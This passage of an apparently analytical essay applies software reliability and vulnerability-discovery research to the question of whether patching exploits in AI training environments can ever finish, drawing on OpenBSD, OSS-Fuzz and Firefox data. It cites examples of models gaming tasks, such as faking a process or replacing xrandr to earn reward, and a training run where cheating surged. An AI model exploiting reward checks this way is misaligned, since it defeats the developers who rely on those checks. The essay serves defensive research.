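Brady and colleagues think Adams's data agree well with this law, but the agreement is best among the rare faults. Adams's two rarest classes are similar in size, while towards the frequent end each class is only about half the size of the next rarer one. As a result, the failure intensity in the example with 1,000 faults falls about threefold between 10 and 100 years of use and fivefold between 100 and 1,000. K/t would give a tenfold fall each time. Reliability also improved more slowly than K/t in Littlewood and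 Strigini's record. This evidence suggests that the law is safer to use as an upper bound than as a forecast.

Its title refers to another result, that testing removes only the minimum number of faults needed for the program to pass its tests. Rare faults that the tests did not trigger all remain. Brady and colleagues also conclude that when a program is assembled from well-tested components, the new code soon causes most of the failures and limits how much reliability the old components can add. Environment developers who reuse a mature scoring program should similarly expect most of the remaining exploits to be in whatever they wrote for the individual task.

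### Finding every exploit in reasonable time

Unequal rates are a serious problem for the premise that searchers find every remaining exploit in reasonable time. In the virtual-display task, for example, a model might build fake packages once in 100 attempts, start a fake process once in 10,000 and replace xrandr once in a million. These rates are invented, but their range is only a little wider than the one in Adams's data. Developers would probably patch the first two exploits within a few tens of thousands of attempts, and the share of attempts that earned reward through an exploit would then fall by 99.99%. Finding the last exploit would take about a million attempts on average, compared with 18,300 to find all three when each appeared once in 10,000.

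A larger number of rare exploits would be just as hard to see. If an environment had 100 exploits and a model used each once in a million attempts, 99 of them would probably remain after 10,000 attempts, and together they would affect only about one attempt in 10,000. Finding all 100 would take about 5.2 million attempts on average. A low and falling rate of exploitation is therefore compatible with almost any number of exploits, and developers cannot use it to show that none remain.

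The same arithmetic gives better results for developers who only want to keep the harm below a set level. If they notice and repair each exploit when it first appears, Bishop and Bloomfield's bound limits the expected combined use of 100 exploits, whatever their rates, to one attempt in 10,000 after about 368,000 attempts. The bound also assumes that each exploit's rate stays constant, but training may make a rare exploit common once it has earned a reward.

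## Whether repair shrinks the number of faults

The calculations so far have assumed that each repair removes its fault and has no other effect. If that were true, and nobody added new code, the number of faults could only fall. But real repairs sometimes miss part of a fault or introduce another, and developers usually keep changing a program while they repair it. The argument's second premise, that each patch removes its target and creates no new exploit, is therefore false for ordinary software if taken literally. Patching can still end under a weaker condition.

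### Imperfect repair

Suppose a repair fails with probability q, leaving the fault in place, and adds r new faults on average. The expected number of faults then falls by 1 − q − r with each repair. If q + r is below 1, a program that starts with N faults needs an average of

N/(1 − q − r)

repairs before none remain. To see why, follow a single fault. Its first repair leaves behind q + r faults on average, and repairing those leaves (q + r)². The total number of repairs is 1 + (q + r) + (q + r)² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − q − r).

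| q + r | Average repairs needed for 100 faults |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.12 | 114 |
| 0.25 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 |

Faulty repairs add little work until q + r gets close to 1. At exactly 1, repairs no longer reduce the number of faults on average. The number may still reach zero by chance, but the average number of repairs needed is infinite. Above 1, the number of faults tends to grow, and the repairs may never end.

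A much weaker premise is therefore enough. Repairs must, on average, introduce fewer faults than they remove, and this must remain true as patches accumulate.

Even so, a program can get less reliable while its number of faults falls. A repair lowers the failure rate by the rate of the fault it removes and raises it by the rates of any faults it adds. Suppose q is 0.07, r is 0.05, and new faults have the same distribution of failure rates as those in Adams's IBM data, where the average fault causes one failure in about 120 years of use. A repair then improves reliability, on average, only if the fault it targets causes failures more often than once in about 2,200 years. A third of Adams's faults were rarer than that. This supports Adams's advice to leave most rare faults alone, at least when the goal is fewer failures rather than fewer faults.

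### How often repairs go wrong

The values of 0.07 and 0.05 come from an analysis of 4,080 security fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. The researchers searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same vulnerability or the original fix. They found 682 vulnerabilities with more than one change and set aside 242 where developers had made all the changes within a day, since these were probably single repairs made in pieces. They then examined 50 of the remaining 440 by hand. In 26 cases the first patch had left the vulnerability partly open, and in 17 it had introduced a new error. Four cases were in both groups.

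Scaling this up to all the vulnerabilities gives about 7% incomplete patches and nearly 5% harmful ones. With a sample of only 50, sampling error alone allows a range of roughly 5% to 9% for incomplete patches and 3% to 7% for harmful ones. Both estimates are also probably too low, because the search missed any later correction that did not mention the earlier patch. Half of the incomplete patches in the sample took developers more than six months to complete.

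Some harmful patches crash the program or break a feature without adding a vulnerability, so r may be well below 0.05 if it counts only new vulnerabilities. Similarly, a patch to an environment can make it reject legitimate solutions, which is a serious defect but not a new exploit.

Other studies found higher rates of incorrect repair for ordinary faults. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled repairs to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the repairs made after release were wrong and affected users. For concurrency faults, which depend on the order in which parallel parts of a program run, 39% of repairs were wrong. Developers who had never worked on the affected files made 27% of the incorrect repairs. If each incorrect repair left one fault, either the original or a new one, removing 100 ordinary faults would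 take between 117 and 132 repairs, and removing 100 concurrency faults would take 164.

The chance that a repair introduces a new defect also depends on the quality of the program. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post, quotes an estimate by Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, that about 7% of repairs do so, rising above 20% in very complex and poorly structured programs. A program that accumulates hurried patches may move towards the higher figure. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes sequences in which repairing one fault introduces a second, and repairing the second introduces a third. If each repair had a 7% chance of introducing a defect, only about one in 200 would start a chain that long.

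All these rates are far enough below 1 for repair to shrink the number of faults in a program that nobody is otherwise changing. The rate for patches to AI environments is less certain. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, an adversary found a new exploit after 84% of first repairs. If each of those repairs had left or created exactly one exploit, q + r would be 0.84, and each original exploit would take 6.4 repairs on average. The true value of q + r is probably lower, since some of the exploits may have existed before the repairs. But a developer with a value of 0.84 would be close to 1, the point at which patching stops reducing the number of exploits.

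### Attacks on flaws that developers had already patched

An incomplete repair is especially useful to an attacker who knows the original flaw. Stone (2022), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, reviewed the 18 zero-days (vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before developers release a patch) that defenders had detected and disclosed that year by mid-June. At least nine were variants of vulnerabilities that developers had already patched, and four were variants of zero-days from 2021.

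The repairs had failed in several ways:

- **The patch blocked one route to the flaw.** In Windows and in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, developers had stopped the sequence of steps in the demonstration attack but left the underlying error. Attackers reached it by another route.
- **The patch checked only part of a condition.** On the iPhone, developers had dealt with a memory error by checking that a size was below a maximum. They did not check that it was above a minimum.
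- **A later change undid the patch.** This happened in Windows and in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. In a separate post, Stone (2022) traced the Safari flaw, which developers fixed in 2013 and reintroduced in 2016. Attackers were exploiting it in 2022.

In the virtual-display task, a patch that rejects only one agent's version of the false xrandr would repeat the Windows mistake.

Stone's figures give the share of detected attacks that used a variant of a known flaw. They don't count the vulnerabilities that developers patched successfully, so they don't show that half of all patches fail. Attackers also choose their targets, and a variant may be easier to find than a new flaw. The share varies from year to year. Stone reports 25% for 2020, and Paganini (2023), in *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*, reports above 40% of 41 zero-days for the whole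 of 2022. The figures do show that a small proportion of faulty repairs can account for a large proportion of successful attacks.

Stone recommends analysing the root cause of each vulnerability, checking the proposed patch against it, and searching for similar flaws elsewhere in the program. The first two steps lower q. With the third, one investigation can remove several faults. If each investigation removed one extra fault on average, with q + r still at 0.12, clearing 100 faults would take about 53 investigations instead of 114.

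### New code

Even perfect repair will not empty a program of faults if developers keep adding new ones. Suppose new faults arrive at an average rate of ν per month, and searchers find and repair each existing fault at rate φ. If M is the expected number of faults present, then

dM/dt = ν − φM.

The number stops changing when arrivals and repairs balance, which happens at M = ν/φ. If two faults arrive each month and searchers find each existing fault at a rate of 0.05 per month, the program settles at 2/0.05 = 40 faults. Starting from N faults, the number after t months is

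M(t) = ν/φ + (N − ν/φ)e^(−φt).

For a program that starts with 100 faults, this gives:

| Months | Faults present | Faults found per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 73 | 3.6 |
| 24 | 58 | 2.9 |
| 60 | 43 | 2.1 |
| Eventually | 40 | 2.0 |

After five years, engineers have repaired about 177 faults, far more than the program had at the start, and 43 remain.

The last column settles at ν, the rate at which new faults arrive, regardless of φ. A constant discovery rate does not determine how many faults are present. A steady two discoveries a month could come from four faults if searchers find each one at a rate of 0.5 per month, or from 400 if the rate is 0.005. Doubling the search effort halves the eventual number of faults, but discoveries rise only temporarily before returning to two a month.

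Imperfect repair somewhat raises the number of faults at which the program settles, to ν/[φ(1 − q − r)], or about 45 in this example if q + r is 0.12.

When faults cause failures at different rates, the ones that rarely cause failures accumulate. If new faults arrive in the proportions that Adams measured, a third of them belong to the class that causes failures least often, but these survive so long that they eventually make up three quarters of the faults present.

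A fault-free program is also unlikely. If faults arrive independently, the probability of having none once the number of faults has settled is e^(−ν/φ), which is negligible when ν/φ is 40. With φ at 0.05 per month, developers could be 95% sure of a fault-free program only if they introduced about one fault every 33 years.

### Code that stays the same

These models predict that the number of faults will fall in code that nobody changes, and the clearest test is to follow a single release for years. Rescorla tried this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), using ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities, to learn whether finding and publishing vulnerabilities makes software safer. If finding them barely reduces the number that remain, publishing one gives attackers a flaw they would have been unlikely to find themselves.

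Rescorla counted the vulnerabilities reported each quarter after release for four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). Neither a linear nor an exponential fit showed a statistically significant decline for any of them. Rescorla then grouped 1,391 vulnerabilities from many programs by the year developers introduced them. Among those introduced from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which exaggerates any decline, gave a half-life of about two and a half years.

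Rescorla concluded that the data could not exclude a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. For Red Hat, the best-fitting line fell by 0.63 reports per quarter each quarter, a steep drop for a release with 51 reports in less than three years, but the reports were so irregular that the drop could have been chance. For Windows NT, the best-fitting line rose slightly over nearly seven years. Rescorla had no measure of how hard people were searching, so growing interest in a widely used product could have hidden a decline in the number of remaining faults.

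Ozment and Schechter repeated the test in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with better data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers make security a priority. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and inspected old versions of the source code to find when each had entered the program. Of these, 87 were already present in version 2.3, where the study began. Code from that version still made up at least 61% of the lines in the final version studied.

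Reports of vulnerabilities in the original code fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. A trend test on the times between reports showed signs of a falling rate after four years, but the result became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth. A study of the same program that lasted three or four years could therefore have reached Rescorla's conclusion.

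The rate of reports declined slowly, and half of the 87 vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years to be reported. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability growth models, and only Musa's logarithmic model both fit the data and predicted the next report acceptably. In that model, the rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. If the same curve held, the rate would take about another 14 years to halve again.

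The software that Ozment and Schechter used also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the vulnerabilities in the original code. This percentage is hard to interpret because the logarithmic model has no finite total number of vulnerabilities. The fall in reports is much better evidence because it does not depend on the model.

OpenBSD is also a favourable case. Ozment and Schechter chose it because finding no decline there would have suggested that less carefully maintained systems had none either. The decline they found does not imply that those systems have one too. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of search effort, and they counted some bundles of repairs to third-party software as single vulnerabilities, which may have made the decline look faster.

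The decline in original vulnerabilities is weak evidence about whether repairs introduce new faults. A vulnerability introduced by a patch would be dated to the patch and not counted as original, so the number of original vulnerabilities can only fall, even if the repairs are careless.

### Code that keeps changing

Ozment and Schechter's record also covers code that developers added or changed after version 2.3. The table groups the vulnerabilities they recorded by the six-month release period in which developers repaired them.

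| Where the vulnerability originated | Repaired in the first seven periods | Repaired in the last eight periods |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 55 | 32 |
| Later code | 18 | 35 |
| Total | 73 | 67 |

Vulnerability reports about the original code fell by about 40%, while those about later code nearly doubled, so the total showed little improvement. Some increase in reports about later code was inevitable because none of it existed at the start, but by the end that code accounted for more than half of the vulnerabilities.

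In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) counted the changes that fixed vulnerabilities in three other projects: the Mozilla software family, which includes the Firefox browser, and two Apache programs, the web server httpd and the application server Tomcat. Economic models of security usually assume diminishing returns, so Neuhaus and Plattner expected fixes to become rarer. They found no convincing sign of this and concluded that the supply of easily fixed vulnerabilities was not yet running out.

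Neuhaus and Plattner's evidence is weaker than Ozment and Schechter's. In Mozilla, the average number of fixes per day fell by 93% after 2007, from about 1.4 to under 0.1, but the developers were moving their work to a different repository, and changes of every kind fell in the old one. The rate of fixes for httpd was roughly constant from 2007. The rate for Tomcat rose, but Neuhaus and Plattner could link only 21 of its 89 vulnerabilities to a fix, and none that were reported before 2008, so at least part of the rise may come from missing records. They also counted code changes instead of vulnerabilities, and one Mozilla advisory, which covered many separate memory errors, accounted for 85 changes.

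In a later study covering a longer period, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues collected 263 vulnerabilities from 22 years of OpenBSD and 1,630 from nine years of Firefox. They dated each vulnerability by tracing the lines its patch changed back to the release that introduced them. For every release, they then calculated the number of vulnerabilities per million lines in the release as a whole, in its new code, and in the code it inherited from the previous release.

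In both programs, the overall density and the density in inherited code mostly fell from release to release. The density in new code went up and down with no clear trend. Shi and colleagues conclude that both programs became more secure but that their developers did not necessarily write safer code. In OpenBSD, overall density rose noticeably only in release 5.6, where developers introduced nine vulnerabilities in new code.

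Old code can therefore improve even if new code does not. The density of vulnerabilities can also fall without their number falling, because the program may be growing. In OpenBSD, however, reports did become less frequent, even with new code included. Shi and colleagues found 149 vulnerabilities from the seven and a half years that Ozment and Schechter had covered, or about 20 a year, and 114 from the following fourteen and a half, or about 8 a year. This suggests that repairs and new faults can balance at a lower number of faults, although people may also have searched less.

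The arrival model fits best where the search is automatic and continuous. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that runs fuzzers on widely used open-source programs. It rebuilds each program as developers change it, discards duplicate reports, and tests past versions to find which changes introduced a fault (*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, 2021). In *Regression Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Zhu and Böhme analysed about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz reports and found that 77% concerned faults introduced by code changes.

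A project that joined OSS-Fuzz usually had an initial burst of two or three reports a day. After fuzzing had removed most of the existing faults, reports continued at a constant three or four a week. The chance that Zhu and Böhme could identify the change responsible for a reported fault was 20% for a project's first report and 92% after a few hundred reports. This pattern matches the arrival model, which predicts that the original stock of faults runs down and discoveries then continue at the rate at which developers introduce new ones.

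Bugs may turn up less steadily in individual projects. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) cites an analysis by Ding and Le Goues, who found long quiet periods in OSS-Fuzz interrupted by bursts of discoveries. The average rate of discovery could still be constant, but a developer who saw one of the quiet periods could easily think there were no more bugs to find.

### Reported faults and existing faults

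Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies disappears when old code is considered separately from new code. Ozment and Schechter followed old code and saw a decline. Neuhaus and Plattner counted fixes in code of every age and saw no clear decline. Zhu and Böhme saw old faults dwindle and new ones replace them. The distinction does not explain Rescorla's results, which concern fixed releases. Errors in the ICAT dates are not a good explanation either, because most of the errors Rescorla identified would have exaggerated a decline. Changes in search effort could explain the results, as could a supply of faults so large that a few years of repair hardly reduced it.

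A second difficulty particularly affects Shi and colleagues' densities. Researchers can count only the vulnerabilities reported by the time they collect their data, and people have had more time to find them in older releases. Recent releases therefore look safer than they are, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

To see how large the effect can be, take the program that has settled at 40 faults, with searchers finding each at a rate of 0.05 per month. Its true number of faults never changes. A researcher who looks back at earlier releases and counts the faults that people have since found would see this:

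| Age of the release when the study ends | Faults actually present at release | Faults known by the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 40 | 38 |
| 3 years | 40 | 33 |
| 2 years | 40 | 28 |
| 1 year | 40 | 18 |
| 6 months | 40 | 10 |

The record seems to show a program that has lost nearly three quarters of its faults in four and a half years.

This effect probably does not explain the whole decline that Shi and colleagues found. Half of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities in their data lasted less than 16 months and 90% lasted less than 7.3 years, so people had probably found most of the vulnerabilities in the early releases by 2020. The improvement over the first decade or so is likely to be real, but the improvement in the last few years is much less certain. The lifetimes are probably underestimates, because they leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

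Counts of reported faults can also understate improvement. OpenBSD's developers added protections that make some vulnerabilities less damaging without removing them, and Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability counts miss this kind of improvement. Similarly, a developer who limits what a model can gain from an exploit may reduce the harm without changing the number of known exploits.

### Environments that keep growing

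If developers change an environment only by patching it, it resembles OpenBSD's original code, and the number of exploits should fall as long as q + r stays below 1, though perhaps slowly. But developers often bring in new code by adding tasks and updating the software that existing tasks depend on, and each patch is new code too.

About 16% of the terminal tasks that Zhong and colleagues audited were exploitable. A developer who added 100 similar tasks a month would add about 16 exploitable ones. If finding and fully repairing each of these took two months on average, the collection would settle at about 33 exploitable tasks as long as the developer kept adding tasks at that rate. Some exploits would always remain, and searchers would keep finding new ones, so patching would not converge in either sense.

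The harm could still settle at an acceptable level. If a model exploits each flawed task d times on average before the developer repairs it, exploited attempts will settle at about 16d a month. This is true whether the exploits are common or rare, because a rare exploit takes longer to find but the model uses it less often in the meantime. The developer can reduce the harm by checking new tasks before adding them, which lowers the 16, or by noticing exploits sooner, which lowers d.

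## How discovery depends on who is searching

Growth models treat the rate at which a fault appears as a property of the program because they assume that the program keeps receiving the same mixture of inputs. The assumption is reasonable for a telephone switch, whose callers are not trying to make it fail. But an attacker chooses inputs to cause a failure and learns from each attempt, so the rate also depends on the attacker.

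Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a Firefox fault that shows how large the difference can be. In a table on a web page, a cell's "rowspan" value sets how many rows the cell covers, and zero means all the remaining rows. Firefox limits large values, but zero bypasses the limit, so a table with more than 65,535 rows overflows the 16 bits that store the number. Fuzzers, which generate pages at random, missed this for years because they hardly ever combine a zero rowspan with such a long table. A searcher who reads the source code, however, can see that the number might not fit. An AI model found the fault in 2026.

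### A separate rate for each searcher

Let φᵢₛ be the rate at which searcher s finds fault i. If each searcher s has spent time tₛ, the expected number of faults found is

Σᵢ (1 − e^(−Σₛ φᵢₛtₛ)).

With one searcher and equal rates, this is the Goel–Okumoto curve.

Suppose a program contains 100 faults. A weak searcher finds each of 40 faults at a rate of 0.1 per week and cannot find the other 60. A strong searcher finds each of the 100 at the same rate. The weak searcher works alone for 50 weeks, and then the strong one takes over. Engineers repair every fault they learn of.

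| Week | Searcher | Faults found so far | New faults per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak | 0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | Weak | 25 | 1.5 |
| 20 | Weak | 35 | 0.5 |
| 50 | Weak, finishing | 40 | 0.03 |
| 50 | Strong, starting | 40 | 6.0 |
| 60 | Strong | 78 | 2.2 |
| 70 | Strong | 92 | 0.8 |
| 100 | Strong | almost 100 | 0.04 |

An engineer who fitted a growth model at week 50 would get an excellent fit and an estimate of about 40 faults in total. That estimate would be correct for the weak searcher, but more than half of the faults would remain, and discoveries would restart at a higher rate than when testing began.

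The weak searcher's rates for the other 60 faults need not be exactly zero. If each rate were 0.0001 per week, the weak searcher would find one of these faults about every three years, too rarely to affect the fit.

Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound does not hold here either, because it assumes an unchanging pattern of use, which a new searcher changes. For 100 faults and 50 weeks of testing, the bound limits the expected failure rate to 0.74 per week, but the strong searcher starts at eight times that rate.

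By week 100 the record has levelled off again, as it had at week 50. It would look the same whether or not there were a further group of faults that neither searcher could find.

The premise that searchers find every remaining exploit in reasonable time is therefore incomplete until it specifies who is searching. To protect one training run, the developer's own searchers need to find only the exploits that the model in training could find. That is still demanding, because the model may be better at finding exploits at the end of the run than at the start.

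### More machines and better methods

A stronger searcher can find faults that a weaker one cannot find even with more work. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, studied the effect of adding machines by running two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines find the same faults in half the time. Finding more faults in the same time is much harder, because each additional fault multiplies the number of machines required.

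The Musa–Okumoto model implies the same relationship. Late in testing, finding one more fault requires e^θ times as much total testing. If that factor is 2, finding ten more faults requires about a thousand times as many machines.

This compute requirement applies to a fuzzer whose method stays the same. Finding the rowspan fault by fuzzing might have taken an impractical number of extra machines, but a searcher with a different method found it. Similarly, a developer whose automated attacker has stopped finding exploits may learn more from trying a different attacker than from running the same one ten times as long.

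### Learning a program

A searcher can also improve while working on a program. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues looked for signs of this in 700 releases of 38 widely used software packages, including operating systems, browsers and servers. They compared the time from a release to its first publicly reported vulnerability with the time from the first report to the second. If the easiest vulnerabilities were found first, the first interval should usually be shorter.

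The first wait was longer than the second in 431 of the 700 releases, or 62%. A constant rate of discovery would produce a longer first wait half the time, and the equal-fault models predict slightly less than half. The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. Clark and colleagues call the first wait a honeymoon and attribute it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the release. They suggest that one discovery may speed up the next by pointing to similar flaws, by leaving the attacker with useful tools, or by attracting other attackers.

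They also found that 77% of the first reported vulnerabilities had existed in earlier versions. This is not very surprising, since new releases usually consist mostly of old code. The honeymoon ratio is a better sign of familiarity. It was almost twice as high for newly introduced vulnerabilities as for inherited ones, so searchers seem to have needed less time with code they already knew.

The evidence has weaknesses. Vendors often announce several vulnerabilities together, which shortens the second wait even if nobody has learned anything. A single vulnerability can also be the first report for many releases, so the 700 cases are not independent. And the median ratio drops to 1.0 when Clark and colleagues account for releases that shipped with an already published vulnerability. This fits their explanation, because attackers knew those flaws in advance, but it means the delay is not a general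 feature of new software.

Even so, finding few flaws soon after release is poor evidence of quality, because searchers may not have learned the program yet. Similarly, in the training run that Lu and colleagues recorded, cheating was rare for 50 steps and then surged, although the environments stayed the same.

### How often two searchers find the same vulnerability

If all searchers found the same faults, fixing those found by one would leave little for the others to find. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how much searchers' findings overlap.

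In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected. They estimated that other people would find and disclose about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris used records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software such as Firefox, Chrome and Android, and estimated that at least two parties independently find 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year.

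The two collections differ in ways that could explain the gap. People who keep exploits for their own use have reason to prefer ones that others are unlikely to find. Ablon and Bogart also counted only rediscoveries that became public, so 5.7% probably underestimates total rediscovery. Herr and colleagues relied on reports to vendors, and a second report is likely only until the vendor publishes a patch.

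Low overlap between searchers' discoveries can mean that the searchers have different abilities, or that there are so many faults that each searcher finds only a small share. For example, if two equally capable searchers each find a random 10% of a program's faults in a year, each will find, on average, only 10% of what the other finds. In either case, repairing the faults one searcher finds leaves most of the other's in place.

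Both estimates predate AI models that can search source code for vulnerabilities. People who use the same model may well find the same vulnerabilities more often.

### Firefox in 2026

In Firefox, new searchers arrived after years of testing. Mozilla had tried older models, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. In early 2026 Anthropic searched Firefox with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report that it found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in Firefox in 2025. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla received more than 100 bug reports in all and called in several engineering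 teams to deal with them.

Mozilla then built its own search system on top of its fuzzing equipment. The system gives a model a particular file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks for a test case that triggers the bug. The model can run the test and discard suspected bugs that turn out not to exist. Many copies work in parallel on different files, and the system removes duplicates by comparing their findings with known bugs.

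Mozilla next switched the system to an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported 271 vulnerabilities from this work, all fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. One bug it found during this work was 15 years old, and another was 20.

Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, and 60 to 70 in February and in March 2026. In April it fixed 423:

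| How people found the bug | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

AI models in Mozilla's system account for about four fifths of the fixes. The other 78 or so are still about three times the number in a normal month. Outside researchers may also have been using AI, and people were probably searching harder, so the stronger model does not explain the whole increase.

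A different company's model found more vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November 2026, introduced a model trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities and confirm that they are real. OpenAI had used it to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). Mozilla rated them high severity and has begun to distribute fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The model also showed that 30 known Firefox problems were more serious than people had thought, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

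The three searches found 14, 180 and 81 high-severity vulnerabilities. These numbers do not measure the models' relative ability, because Anthropic ran the first search, Mozilla ran the second with its own system, and OpenAI ran the third. The searches probably used different amounts of computing, and Firefox changed over the year.

### Counts that cannot be compared

The number of vulnerabilities fixed in each Firefox release is an imperfect measure of what happened next, because Mozilla has changed two things that affect it.

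Mozilla used to group many of the bugs it found internally under a single CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In Firefox 150, three CVEs covered 316 bugs. By October, Mozilla was giving every bug its own CVE (Mozilla, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158*, 2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer (*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026) warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, partly because vendors don't have to assign CVEs to vulnerabilities they discover themselves.

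Mozilla has also released new versions more often since September. OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026) describes a two-week cycle instead of the usual four weeks. Each release now covers about half as much time, so it would contain fewer fixes even if people found bugs at the same rate.

*Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) rates 108 of them as high severity, 52 as moderate and 7 as low. A week later, Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159.0.1* (2026) listed just one. Firefox 159.0.1 was only a small update between regular versions, so the drop does not mean that the supply of vulnerabilities had run out.

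If every two-week release fixed as many bugs as Firefox 159, the total would be about 360 a month, not far below April's 423. This rough estimate is based on a single release, but it gives no sign that discoveries had returned to their 2025 level.

### Whether Firefox is running out of vulnerabilities

Mozilla believes that searchers can eventually find everything. "The defects are finite", it wrote when it announced the 271 vulnerabilities. Few people would dispute that about a program of fixed size, so Mozilla's more important claim is that AI models can now find the defects. It had seen no category or complexity of vulnerability that human experts could find and Mythos Preview could not, and the model had found none that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla expects this to continue, because engineers design Firefox in modules that people can reason about.

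If this is right, there is no large group of faults that only a still stronger searcher could find, and the strong searcher in the example is close to the strongest possible. Mozilla's second observation is more convincing because its system confirms a bug by running a test case, so even a bug that nobody understood would show up as a crash. But the observation covers only bugs that the model found, and there could be others that neither the model nor the experts can find.

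Better searchers can greatly reduce the number of vulnerabilities even if some always remain. In the earlier example of a program that gains two faults a month, searchers who worked ten times as fast would leave it with four faults on average instead of 40. Mozilla plans to scan changes as developers add them, which would catch some faults even sooner. It also argues that making faults easier to find favours defenders, since attackers can no longer rely on months of expert work to find something that the developers' own tools miss.

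Structural fixes also support Mozilla's optimism. Firefox confines a web page's code in a sandbox, and researchers had repeatedly escaped it by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit behaviour. Mozilla made the prototypes unchangeable by default instead of repairing each case. It later saw in its logs that the AI models had tried many times to escape by altering prototypes and failed.

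The main evidence on the other side is the 81 vulnerabilities that OpenAI found in Firefox after Mozilla had been searching with strong models for months. Mozilla wrote in the spring that it had not reached the end of Firefox's hidden bugs, so further discoveries were to be expected. It is less clear whether the 81 were old flaws that earlier searches had missed or recent ones in new code. Old flaws would suggest that the earlier models had found only part of what was there, while recent ones would suggest that the stock of old flaws may be shrinking as developers add new ones, as in the longer Firefox and OpenBSD record.

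New code could also become harder to search. Mozilla warns that as AI does more of the development, programs may become too hard for people to understand, and bugs may grow more complex at least as fast as searchers improve. Its argument that bugs can be exhausted depends on keeping the code understandable.

Knowing when each vulnerability entered the code would help settle whether the original supply is running out. Mozilla maintains extended-support versions of Firefox, such as version 115, which receive security fixes but few new features. If the original supply is running out, each new model should find fewer vulnerabilities in that old code than the last one did, even with at least as much computing. Successive counts of 200, 30 and 4, for example, would support Mozilla's position. If each stronger model found another hundred or so, the supply would look much larger than any one searcher's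 record suggests.

A second test would have two models search the same version independently before anyone repairs what they find. If each found 100 vulnerabilities and 90 were the same, a simple estimate of the total would be 100 × 100/90, or about 111. If only 10 were the same, the estimate would be 1,000. This method assumes that the second model is equally likely to find the vulnerabilities the first found and the ones it missed. Models with similar training probably find the same easy ones and miss the same hard ones, which would make the estimate too low.

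Environment developers can run both tests more easily than Mozilla can. They can keep an unpatched copy of an environment, give each new model the same number of attempts on it, and record which exploits each one finds.

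## What a search that finds nothing shows

Growth models estimate how many exploits remain by extending a curve of past discoveries, and a new searcher can make that curve useless. Other methods work without a curve, using the number of failed attempts, how often each exploit was found, and how much two searchers' finds overlap.

### The limit after repeated failures

Suppose each attack on an environment succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. A long run of failures is unlikely if p is large, so it is evidence that p is small. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

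p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

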